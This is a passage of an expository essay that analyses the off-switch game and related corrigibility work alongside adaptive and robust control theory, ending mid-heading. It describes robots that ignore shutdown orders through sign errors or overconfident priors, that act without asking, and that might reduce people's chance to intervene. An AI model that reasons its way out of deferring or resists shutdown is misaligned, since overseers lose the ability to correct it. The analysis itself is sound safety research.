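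*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's reliability in each case. The formula therefore still applies when g and l are averages over many possible outcomes, as long as the person's chance of error doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

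Deferring changes the result only when the person refuses, so a robot defers only if her refusal would convince it that the action is bad on balance. A robot with p = 0.999 that expects her to err 5% of the time expects a refusal in about 5.1% of cases. After a refusal, it would still be 98% sure that the action was good and would value it at about +8, so it acts without deferring.

Mistaken approvals matter less to this choice. If the person never refused a good action, the robot would lose nothing by asking, however many bad actions she let through. But asking may itself reduce the robot's utility. At p = 0.999, even an infallible person would save the robot only 0.1 per decision on average, so any reduction larger than that would end deference. Benavoli and colleagues proved that once communication reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

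The pattern can be more complicated when several robots share one supervisor. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) mapped when two robots would accept supervision, given their beliefs about their situation and the person's reliability. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, a robot sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less reliable.

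### What a wrong belief costs

None of this is a fault if the robot's figures are right. Suppose it believes that p is 0.999 and that the person's error rate ε is 5%. It expects 9.89 from acting and 9.49 from deferring, so it acts without asking. Now suppose it is right about ε but its prior is wrong, and the action is good only half the time. The robot still acts without asking, because it still believes that p is 0.999. Acting is then worth 5 − 50 = −45, whereas deferring would have been worth +2.25 because the person would have stopped 95% of the bad actions.

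A wrong model of the person can also end deference. Suppose the robot correctly believes that p is 0.95 but thinks the person errs 40% of the time, when she really errs 5% of the time. Since 40% is above the threshold of 34.5%, the robot acts without asking and gets 4.5 on average instead of 8.8. The loss from the opposite mistake is smaller here. If she really errs 40% of the time and the robot assumes 5%, it defers and gets 3.7 instead of 4.5.

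A robot could come to underrate people by forcing them to choose between things they can't compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person in this position looks irrational to a robot, because she may answer the same question differently on different occasions. They note that developers usually collect preference data for language models this way, asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that neither is better. Suppose she can't compare the options in a fifth of the questions and answers those at random. A robot that assumes there is always a right answer could conclude that she errs 10% of the time, even if she makes no mistakes on the rest. If it applied that error rate to the off switch and was 99% sure of its action, it would stop deferring.

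A wrong human model can also distort p. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her true preferences, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

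*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of people with several kinds of irrationality. Assuming the wrong kind damaged the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she only makes random mistakes concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

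A small error in the human model doesn't necessarily cause a large error about what people want. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that made the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but they had to choose those biases adversarially. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Even then, a small error can matter to a very confident robot. In the two-outcome game, lowering p from 0.999 to 0.99 hardly changes the value of acting but raises the deference threshold from 1% to 9%.

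### Misleading signals

Neth changes the hotel example so that the robot is more confident. The robot now believes the room is worth between −10 and 90 to the owner, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot still defers, but gains only 0.5 by deferring.

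Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε. The average gain is 45 and the average loss is 5, so the deference threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 40.5), or about 1.2%. If the robot thinks more than 1.2% of her answers are misleading, it books without asking. Neth thinks a higher rate is plausible. The robot might mishear the owner, or she might lie, deceive herself or have strategic reasons for hiding what she wants. Even if misleading answers are rarer than 1.2%, a robot confident enough in its action will still not defer.

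The 1.2% figure depends on which mistakes the robot expects. Neth assumes that the owner is as likely to give a misleading answer about a room worth 80 as about one worth 1. In the noisy model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the owner errs mostly when little is at stake. With the same prior, the robot then keeps deferring until β reaches about 6.6, when the owner is wrong about 8% of the time. So deference is less fragile if people's mistakes are mostly about things that matter little to them. Mishearing and lying need not follow that pattern, and a designer who assumes they do may add another error to the human model.

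A designer might try to make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because a robot needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A robot that assumed people never mislead would be bad at those tasks, so people would be less likely to use it.

Neth also argues that the comparison with free information doesn't fully hold, because deferring is not the same as learning. The theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, concerns an agent that learns something and then chooses among all its original options. A robot that defers gives up one of those options, since it can't hear a refusal and then book the room anyway. If 2% of the owner's answers are misleading, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because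 the robot would book whatever she said. A robot can therefore value information about what people want and still not let them stop it.

Some robots might not value the information either. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that agents sometimes prefer not to learn if they give extra weight to the worst case or use imprecise probabilities. An agent that is unsure whether it will update correctly can also have reason to refuse free information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real robots will probably have to approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced robot might take this into account.

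### A robot that is missing part of what people care about

In the two-outcome game, the designer gives the robot a wrong p. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that comes to misjudge a person because its model leaves out something she cares about. The value to her of each action she can order is a weighted sum of the action's features. She knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying.

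In the simulations, the person chose among 10 actions with 10 features, and β was 2. The weights and features were drawn at random from normal distributions. Some robots had too few features and others too many, and the simulations measured how often each robot obeyed and how much reward it earned.

A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than one with the right model. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. When the model instead had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than one with the right model. It still had a positive autonomy advantage, which rose towards the maximum as the robot learned.

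One of their smaller examples helps explain why missing features matter. Three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No choice of weights makes the middle action the best, so a robot that knows only these features never follows an order to take it. Now suppose there is a third feature on which the middle action scores 1 and the others score 0. It might be how close a cup stays to the table, as in the robot arm example of Bobu and colleagues. If the person's weights are 1, 1 and 3, the middle action is worth 3 to her and the last is worth 2, so she orders the middle one. A robot without the third feature can explain her order only as a mistake. If it has learned that she likes the first two features, it takes the last action instead.

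Extra features have the opposite effect because they give the robot more ways to explain an order. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest including too many features rather than too few. The actions in their simulations were random lists of numbers, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real household. The simulated robots also acted on the weights that made the person's orders most probable. That estimate leads to the same actions whatever value of β the designer assumes, but a robot that averages over its posterior can act differently if β is wrong.

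### A sign error that no order can correct

The robot with missing features is still right about how the features it knows about contribute to value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) instead considers a programming error in the reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot works towards a reward that only the person knows.

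In Carey's first game, the robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and tells the robot which action to take. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it adds 52θ to the value of the risky action instead of subtracting it:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
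|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value to a robot with the error | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the error prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and each time the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95% of cases, the expected value is −1.05, so she would be better off without the robot.

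Carey's second game adds an off switch. After the robot has started on the risky path, the person can order it to shut down, which would give her 0 instead of −50. But the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 if it continues, so it ignores the order and the loss of 2.5 remains.

This robot assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99% of the time, and it starts with the correct probabilities for θ. But according to its reward function, shutting down is never the best choice. A shutdown order is therefore equally improbable whether θ is 0 or 1, so the order doesn't change the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot concludes that the person has made one of her rare mistakes. If it assumed that she never made mistakes, the order would have zero probability under its model, and Bayes' rule would be undefined.

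Carey explains why earlier theorems don't rule this out. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that does what is best according to its posterior never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. But their proof assumes the posterior is correct. In Carey's games, the sign error makes the posterior wrong, and it will not converge on the truth.

Carey says the same of the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Under that theorem, the robot has a positive incentive to defer if the person is rational and the robot thinks the action could be bad. The faulty robot is certain that continuing is good and allows for a small rate of human error. In the two-outcome game, its certainty corresponds to p = 1, where the deference threshold is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a robot with no uncertainty has no reason to defer to a person who might err.

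Carey chose the 10% chance of error and the loss of 50 as illustrations, so the games don't measure how common such errors would be. He argues that a wrong prior or a wrong rate of discounting future rewards could cause the same failure. He also points out that an off switch is meant for cases in which other safeguards have failed, so one that works only when the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors is least reliable when people most need it. Carey then tested robots hard-coded to obey shutdown orders.

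A robot with no doubt about its goal may ignore the switch and also try to make people less likely to intervene. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent that sees no corrective value in human oversight will treat it only as a risk to its goal. Such an agent would benefit from reducing that risk if it could do so with little enough effort. The off-switch game includes this possibility only in a simple form, because disabling the switch and acting without asking are the same move in the game.

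### Disobeying can be the right choice

These results don't mean that a robot should always defer. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should give control to its owner when she takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual by accident. A robot that always obeys can never make better decisions than the person giving the orders.

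Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot with a correct model sometimes disobeys a person who isn't perfectly rational. In their simulations, a robot with the right features became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who erred more eventually gained more from a robot that didn't always obey, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

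The two-outcome game also supports this view. If the true value of p is 0.999 and the person's true error rate is 5%, a robot that always defers leaves her about 0.4 worse off per decision. Almost all the proposals she refuses would have been good for her.

Neth accepts that a robot can be rational when it doesn't defer, and that its behaviour looks acceptable to an outsider if its prior is reasonable. But the same reasoning can look very bad if the prior is strange. He uses Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and thinks their answer might be misleading, it will go ahead without asking.

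The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down a reward function that captures everything people want. Neth argues that writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. If deference depends on the prior, designers still have to specify something they probably can't get right.

He also answers the objection that failures to defer might be very rare. A single failure could be catastrophic if the robot can do something irreversible, and people send misleading signals about what they want often enough that he sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare.

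With the earlier figures, acting without asking gains 0.4 over deferring if the robot is right that p is 0.999, but loses 47.25 if p is really 0.5. So if more than about 1 in 118 of the robots that are 99.9% sure are wrong in this way, people would be better off if all those robots deferred. A robot can't tell from its own beliefs which group it is in, because both groups make the same calculation.

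A designer could make the robot's prior account for the chance that it is wrong, but only if the designer knew how often such priors are wrong and in what way. If 1 in 100 were wrong, this adjustment would lower p to about 0.994 and raise the deference threshold to about 5.7%, so the robot would defer to a person who errs 5% of the time.

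## The view that the learning agent should be kept and its model repaired

A designer who knows roughly how a model is wrong can often allow for the error without giving up learning. Adaptive control is the best precedent. Nguyen writes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics* that instability in an adaptive controller contributed to the crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes in the 1960s. In the 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues showed that the published stability proofs didn't cover realistic plants. Engineers kept using adaptation but changed how they did it. Annaswamy and Fradkov divide that decade's remedies into those that kept the update law and relied on sufficiently varied commands, and those that changed the law.

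On this view, the failures of adaptive controllers discredit particular algorithms and assumptions, and so does the failure of a robot that stops deferring because of a wrong prior or a wrong β. Milli and colleagues come close to this position. They want robots that eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but think designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience while their models are still unreliable.

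### Why slow adaptation can work

The MIT rule of 1958 shows what a simple change can achieve. It adjusts a setting θ so as to reduce the squared error:

dθ/dt = −γe(∂e/∂θ)

The derivative is how much the error would change if the setting rose slightly. The controller has to calculate it from the engineer's model, because the true plant is unknown. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can cause instability when the phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is large enough.

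Suppose the controller sends the motor a voltage hr, with no feedback, and adjusts only h. It aims to make the motor's speed match m, the output of the engineer's model 2/(s + 1) for the command r. If the model is right, the speed is hm, its derivative with respect to h is m, and the ideal setting is h = 1. The rule is then dh/dt = −γem.

Now let the true motor include the extra factor that Rohrs and colleagues added. When the command is a sine wave, m is a sine wave of some size a. The extra factor multiplies the size of the motor's response by g and delays it by a phase lag φ. If γ is small, h hardly changes during one cycle, so only the average of em matters. Engineers call this step averaging, and it gives

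average dh/dt = −γ(a²/2)(hg cos φ − 1)

If the lag is under 90°, cos φ is positive and h settles at 1/(g cos φ). With a command at 1 radian per second, h settles at 1.01, almost the ideal value. At 8 radians per second it is stable but inaccurate, settling at 2.2. At 16.1 radians per second the lag is 94°, and h rises without limit.

When the command contains several sine waves, their effects add up. If one wave is at 1 radian per second and another is at 16.1, the faster one would have to be about 66 times as large to make h diverge. So slow adaptation works if most of the command's energy lies at frequencies where the model and the plant are less than a quarter of a cycle out of phase.

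Kokotovic and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*. Older proofs required the error path to stay within the 90° limits at every frequency. Under the new criterion, the path can exceed them at some frequencies, as long as the energy at frequencies within the limits outweighs the energy at those outside. If the frequencies outside the limits dominate, the settings drift however slowly the controller adapts.

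The criterion also suggests a better way to use filters. Rohrs and colleagues had found that filtering just the error moved the destabilising frequency but did not remove it. If the engineer applies the same filter to the error and to the signal that multiplies it, the phase between them stays the same and the destabilising frequencies have less influence. The engineer needs to know roughly where those frequencies begin.

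The result requires a plant that is stable when the settings are held fixed, and signals that do not depend on the adaptation. In an adaptive controller the signals do depend on it, so the guarantee holds only near a run that is already well behaved. Slow adaptation is also of little use to an aircraft whose behaviour changes quickly.

### Changing the update law

The earlier run with a zero command and a constant disturbance of 3.0 shows what the modified laws do. In that run, the error settled at 3/(1 + 2K), and the original law, with γ = 1, raised K from 0.65 until the loop became unstable at about K = 17.

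A dead zone switches off adaptation when the error is small enough for the disturbance to explain it:

- dK/dt = γey if |e| is greater than d
- dK/dt = 0 otherwise

At the ideal setting, K = 1, this disturbance causes an error of 1. An engineer who knows this can set d = 1, and K then rises from 0.65 to 1 and stops. The drawback is that the controller does not correct errors smaller than d. The engineer also needs a bound on the disturbance, but in this example the bound can be rough, because K stays below 17 unless the engineer underestimates the disturbance by a factor of about 12.

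A dead zone also stops the drift caused by disturbances that fade away. Nguyen gives an example in which both the disturbance and the error shrink to zero, but so slowly that the setting still drifts without limit. With a dead zone, the drift would end once the error fell below d.

Leakage, also called sigma modification, continually pulls the setting back towards zero:

dK/dt = γ(ey − σK)

With σ = 0.1, K settles at 2.5 in the same run. But if the disturbance disappears and the command stays at zero, the leak shrinks K by about two thirds every ten seconds, so the controller loses what it has learned. A variant called e-modification multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so K decays more slowly when the error is small. Gaudio and colleagues point out that leakage is the same as ridge regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large parameters to prevent overfitting.

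Nguyen says that these modifications gain robustness by giving up exact tracking of the reference model. He also found that each modification he tried on the plant of Rohrs and colleagues had a minimum strength, below which the plant remained unstable. For the two kinds of leakage, engineers have to find suitable values by trial and error. Nguyen's own version uses a leak of νy²K, with a matching term for h, and he could calculate its effect when adaptation is very fast. His equations also give the steady speed, which is 4/(4 + ν) times the command:

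| Strength of the leak (ν) | Phase margin | Speed for a steady command of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.117 | 0° | 0.97 |
| 0.426 | 45° | 0.90 |
| 1 | 78° | 0.80 |

At 0.117 the loop is on the edge of instability. A comfortable margin of 45° leaves the motor running about 10% too slowly.

Parameter projection sets a hard limit on the setting. In Hussain and colleagues' version, the ordinary law applies until K comes within 10% of its limit, after which K rises more slowly and stops rising at the limit. They kept h at 1.5 and limited K to 16.7, just below the point of instability. Under the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, which destabilises the loop when K has no limit, K took about 1,378 seconds to reach the region near the limit and then stayed there.

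Their proof that every signal stays bounded covers any starting value of K within the limits. It mainly requires the loop to be stable when K is held at its limit. The limit must also be high enough to include the ideal setting for every plant the engineer considers possible. So the engineer needs to know something about the missing dynamics. If the missing factor were the slower one that Rohrs and colleagues also tried, the loop would become unstable at K = 4.4, and a limit of 16.7 would not prevent this.

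Bounded signals don't guarantee good performance either. With a constant command of 10, K entered the region near its limit after 1.8 seconds, left it at 9.82 seconds, and re-entered it at 9.84 seconds. This cycle continued indefinitely.

Normalisation divides the update by a measure of the signal's size:

dK/dt = γey/(1 + μy²)

Dividing by the size of the signals solves a problem in the proofs. The effect of missing dynamics usually grows with the signals in the loop, so an engineer can't assume a bound on that effect without first assuming that the signals are bounded, which is what the proof is supposed to show. After the division, the effect is bounded however large the signals become. Landau and colleagues use this to turn missing dynamics into a bounded disturbance, which a dead zone can handle if the missing dynamics are small enough. They add that the dead zone is not always necessary,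 though a small one is always useful in practice.

Normalisation slows learning when the signals are large. With μ = 1, a signal of 10 makes the update 101 times smaller. Normalisation would also not be enough by itself in the run with a constant disturbance, because the right-hand side would still be positive and K would drift past 17, only later.

### What recent theorems guarantee

Newer results need less prior knowledge. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics*, combine a dead zone with damping that gets stronger as a single number z rises:

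dz/dt = Γe^(−z) max(V − ε, 0)

Here V measures how far the plant's measured state is from its target, Γ sets the speed of adaptation, and ε is a tolerance chosen by the designer. While V is above ε, z rises and the damping increases. The theorem guarantees that any excess of V over ε shrinks to zero and that z stops at a finite value. The designer doesn't need to know any bound on the disturbances or the unknown parameters.

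However, the theorem doesn't cover the motor of Rohrs and colleagues. The theorem requires the control input to act directly on the measured state, at the same point as the uncertain terms, so that the controller could cancel them if it knew them. In the motor, the voltage first has to pass through the dynamics that the model leaves out. Moreover, that loop became unstable because its gain could only rise.

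In *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Li (2026) studies a controller that fits a model to all past data by least squares and acts as if the fitted model were true. The model can be nonlinear, and many neural networks qualify. Li proves that the loop remains stable if the dynamics missing from the model are smaller, relative to the signals, than some threshold. The result doesn't require the commands to be varied or the parameters to converge to their true values.

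The theorem still requires that the parameters lie in a known bounded set, that the controller can solve the model for the input that produces a desired output, and that keeping the output under control doesn't take ever larger inputs. The performance bound also weakens as the number of parameters grows. The bound on the extra squared error contains a term proportional to δ^(4/(d+2)), where δ is the relative size of the missing dynamics and d is the number of parameters. This term doesn't shrink with time. Making the missing dynamics 1,000 times smaller makes the term 10 times smaller with 10 parameters, but less than 3% smaller with 998. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

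Li also shows why the set of parameters has to be bounded. In his example, the target is zero and the output starts at 1. Over the range that matters, each new output of the true plant equals the last input. Each candidate model matches the plant except in a narrow window of outputs, where it predicts a shortfall. At every step, the controller selects the model whose window is centred on the current output. None of the earlier data fall in that window, so the model fits them perfectly. The controller then doubles its input to make up for a shortfall that doesn't exist, and the output doubles. The output grows without limit, even though there is no noise and there are no missing dynamics. If the windows could lie only within a bounded range, the output would soon leave that range and the doubling would stop.

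### Repairs for a robot that defers

The best-understood repair for a wrong β is to estimate the person's preferences differently. Milli and colleagues model the probability that a person orders an action with features x as proportional to exp(w·x/β), where w lists the weights she gives to the features. A maximum-likelihood robot acts on the weights that make her past orders most probable.

A wrong β does not affect this robot's choices, because the weights and β appear in the formula only as the ratio w/β. Suppose her orders are most probable when this ratio equals v. A robot that assumes β = 1 estimates the weights as v, and one that assumes β = 4 estimates them as 4v. The second robot assigns every action four times the value but ranks the actions in the same order, so it makes the same choice.

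A robot that acts on its posterior mean doesn't have this protection, because its prior stays the same when β changes. For example, suppose a robot's prior for how much more its owner values rich risotto than light is a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. She then picks the rich dish six times out of eight:

| Assumed β | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
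| 4 | 4.39 | −0.44 |

The maximum-likelihood robot serves the rich dish in both cases. The posterior-mean robot serves it only if it assumes β = 1, because a higher β makes it rely less on her choices and more on its prior.

This protection depends on the person being noisily rational, with the same β for every choice. Suppose she cares equally about butter and salt but judges butter carefully (β = 1) and salt carelessly (β = 4). A robot that assumes a single β will conclude that salt matters to her only a quarter as much as butter. It will then calculate that she gains from a change that improves the butter by 1 and worsens the salt by 2, when she would actually lose. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

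This repair makes obedience to orders less sensitive to β, but in the off-switch game it also discards the uncertainty that gives a robot a reason to propose an action and wait for approval.

The opposite repair is to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, for example by programming it to treat a customer's signals about how much she values an action as noisier than they are. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, value was highest when the robot had the correct posterior, and reaching a given incentive to defer meant losing more value as the number of possible actions rose from one to four to eight.

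A small example shows how the loss arises. Two actions have prior means of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The customer indicates values of 0 for the first and 2 for the second, with a noise variance of 1. The correct posterior means are 0.5 and 1, so the robot should propose the second action. If the designer tells the robot that the noise variance is 9, it calculates 0.9 and 0.2 and proposes the first. The robot is now more uncertain, so it has more reason to defer, but the off switch only lets the customer refuse the first action. She can't use it to tell the robot that the second would be better.

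### Which repairs work for the same reason

The maximum-likelihood robot copes with a wrong β for the same reason that an adaptive controller copes with a motor of unknown strength. Suppose the motor's equation contains an unknown positive number b where the engineer's model has a 2. The earlier stability proof still works, with V = e²/2 + b(H² + J²)/(2γ), because the ideal settings change to compensate for b, just as the robot's estimated weights change to compensate for β. Both methods need the sign to be right. If b were negative, the controller would push the motor the wrong way, and if a person usually chose the worse option, the robot would learn the opposite of what she wants. Neither method helps with errors that rescaling can't correct, such as missing dynamics or a systematic human bias.

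Assuming a larger β has much the same effect as adapting more slowly. The robot that assumed β = 1 was 99.8% sure of its owner's taste after she had picked the rich dish three times in a row. With β = 4, it would need 12 such picks to be equally sure. Like slow adaptation, this helps if the evidence supports the right conclusion on average. If her choices are consistently misleading, it only delays the mistake. A larger β and a dead zone both make the learner attribute more of the data to noise, but a dead zone can stop the drift completely, whereas the robot with a larger β keeps becoming more confident.

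A designer could borrow the idea of projection by capping the robot's confidence. In the two-outcome game with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, a robot whose confidence can't exceed 99% will defer to anyone who errs less than 9.2% of the time. Like the limit on K, the cap works however misleading the data are, because it keeps the learned quantity out of the range where the guarantee fails. It also requires similar outside knowledge, because the designer has to know the possible loss and how often the person errs. A 99% cap would not make the robot defer to someone who errs 15% of the time. The faulty robot in Carey's example expected to gain whatever happened, so capping its probabilities without correcting its rewards would change nothing.

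Milli and colleagues also limit the size of the estimated weights, but they do it to ensure that a maximum-likelihood estimate exists, not to keep the robot out of a dangerous range. Without a limit, there may be no such estimate after a single order, because larger weights always make the order more probable. Any sufficiently high limit solves this problem.

They also suggest a period in which the robot obeys every order before it starts acting on its own estimate. This resembles slow adaptation, since both give the learner time to collect data. But if the robot's model is missing a feature, waiting doesn't add it, and the robot can become disobedient as soon as the period ends. The period helps with a missing feature only if the robot also uses it to test its model.

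Leakage and exaggerated noise are more closely related. Leakage corresponds to a ridge penalty, which has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. Increasing the leak therefore gives the default more weight relative to the data, just as exaggerating the noise gives the robot's prior more weight. Both cause a bias towards the default, and both are safe only if the default is safe. The motor is stable at K = 0, so leakage pulls K towards a safe value, but many aircraft would be unstable with their controllers switched off. If a robot starts out 99.9% sure that a harmful action is good, its default is wrong, and exaggerating the noise in its owner's choices would make that belief last longer.

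## The view that the policy should be safe across a whole set of models

Most repairs in adaptive control depend on something the engineer already knows, such as a limit on K or a bound on the disturbance. Robust control starts from that kind of knowledge. The engineer writes down every plausible model of the plant, then looks for one controller that works for all of them. A robot's designer could do the same with the robot's beliefs about people. The designer would list the values p and β might have and choose a policy that is acceptable for all of them, rather than trying to get either exactly right.

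### One controller for many plants

The control course text from MIT OpenCourseWare assumes only that the real plant belongs to an uncertainty set, a collection of possible plants. A controller has robust stability if the loop is stable for every plant in the set, and robust performance if it also performs acceptably for each one.

The main tool for proving this is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. The gain of a system here means the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, with the signal's size measured over its whole length. Suppose that a controlled plant has gain G, so a disturbance of size d causes an error x no larger than Gd. Suppose also that dynamics missing from the model turn the error into an extra disturbance of at most Fx. Then

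x ≤ G(d + Fx)

If GF is less than 1, this rearranges to x ≤ Gd/(1 − GF). For example, with G = 2 and F = 0.4, the missing dynamics can raise the amplification of disturbances from 2 to at most 10. If GF is 1 or more, the inequality puts no limit on x. The argument uses only the size of the missing dynamics, so a single calculation covers all missing dynamics up to that size.

The motor of Rohrs and colleagues is an example of this with a fixed feedback gain K. The true motor differs from the engineer's model by a relative error of 13% at 1 radian per second, which peaks at 116% near 21 radians per second. The rest of the loop feeds that error back through the transfer function 2K/(s + 1 + 2K). The loop is stable if the magnitude of the relative error times the magnitude of this transfer function is less than 1 at every frequency. This condition holds for K up to 17.02, only slightly below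 the true stability limit of 17.03.

The loss is much greater if the engineer knows only that the error never exceeds 116% at any frequency, because the test then allows K only up to 3.2. For a single linear loop, NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) describes the small-gain condition as necessary as well as sufficient, and the proof constructs an uncertainty that destabilises any loop that fails the condition. Here, one such uncertainty is a relative error of −116%, which means that the motor turns slowly backwards. With K above 3.2, the feedback would drive that motor out of control.

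An engineer who has seen the motor turn the right way knows that this plant is impossible, but a bound on size alone can't express that knowledge. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* points out that the small-gain theorem doesn't use any special structure in the uncertainty set, so it can reject controllers that would work on every plant the engineer considers possible.

That caution reduces performance. The motor's steady error under the constant disturbance of 3.0 used earlier is 0.41 with K = 3.2 and 0.10 with K = 15. For linear controllers with quadratic costs, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on how much performance a robust controller loses when the model is right. The loss depends on how far the controller's feedback gains are from the optimal ones.

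### Adaptive controllers with a finite gain

The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied cannot pass this test. Their adaptation loops have infinite gain, so GF is infinite however small the missing dynamics are.

Avoiding adaptation is not always possible, however. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies nearly the simplest plant that raises the problem. At each step, the state x becomes ax + u + w, where u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance of size at most 1. The constant a is unknown but lies between −M and M. A fixed controller u = −kx is stable only if k is within 1 of a. If M is 3, no k is within 1 of both −3 and 3, so no fixed linear controller is safe for the whole set.

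Ho's controller tracks every value of a that is consistent with the data so far and acts as if the middle value were true. With M = 3, its first estimate is 0. The first disturbance can push the state from 0 to 1 without revealing anything about a. If a is really 3, the next disturbance can then push the state to 4. That state is possible only if a is 3, so the data now determine a exactly, and the controller can cancel its effect from then on. Ho proves that the worst peak this controller allows is 1 + M and that no controller can guarantee less. If a were known from the start, the worst peak would be 1.

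The guarantee applies only if the set contains the true model. Suppose a is really 0, the state is 1, and a disturbance of 1.5 arrives when the controller assumes that disturbances never exceed 1. The controller concludes that a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which excludes the true value. The guarantee also depends on a being constant. Ho notes that if a could change at every step, no controller could keep the state bounded once M reached 1.

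In *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024) design adaptive controllers that have a finite gain for every plant in a finite set. The controller runs an estimator for each candidate plant and chooses inputs for the worst combination of plant and disturbance. Because the gain is finite, the small-gain theorem also covers plants slightly outside the set.

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, extends this kind of guarantee to a continuous set in which even the direction of the input's effect is unknown. For the unstable plant in his example, the guarantee implies that the state's overall size is at most about 32 times that of the disturbances. By the small-gain theorem, the loop should therefore tolerate missing dynamics of up to about 3% of the size of the state. In the simulation, the controller did nothing for three steps because learning was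 not yet worthwhile. It then applied a random input for one step and quickly learned the plant's parameters. The result requires a single input and exact knowledge of how the plant behaves without it.

Ho's controller never applies inputs just to learn about the plant, and he proves that doing so would raise its worst peak. Rantzer's result concerns a different problem. Ho's controller can learn the unknown number whenever the state is away from zero, whereas Rantzer's can't learn what its input does without using it. Ho also judges a controller by its worst moment, while Rantzer uses the total over time, so one bad step matters less in Rantzer's measure.

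The small-gain theorem becomes very restrictive when the uncertainty set is large. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) proves that for a plant like Ho's, any adaptive controller must have a gain of at least M/8. If M is 1,000, the theorem allows for missing dynamics of at most 0.8%. The allowance shrinks exponentially as the number of state variables grows.

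They also show that a controller can do better than the theorem suggests. With d state variables, their controller tolerates missing dynamics of up to 1/(12√d) of the size of the state, however large M is. That is 8.3% for one variable and 0.8% for a hundred. The controller assumes a limit on the disturbances and applies inputs large enough to outweigh the disturbances and the missing dynamics. It estimates the plant from the responses, then settles on a fixed control law. If the state grows more than the assumed limit allows, the limit was too low, so the controller raises it and starts again.

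The bound on how much this controller amplifies disturbances grows exponentially with d, which earlier work had shown to be unavoidable. The method also needs as many independent inputs as state variables. Chen and colleagues show why some such condition matters with an example plant that has two unstable variables, where the input affects the first only through a weak link from the second. If unmodeled dynamics are just strong enough to cancel that link, no controller can affect the first variable, so an uncertainty set that includes those dynamics has no safe controller, adaptive or not.

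Even where a safe controller exists, dynamics missing from the model can cause a permanent loss. In *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024), the loss from having to learn includes a term that grows linearly with time, and more slowly when the model is better. Li adds that a larger neural network may leave less of the plant unmodelled but may also reduce how much unmodelled behaviour the loop can tolerate.

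### A class of people

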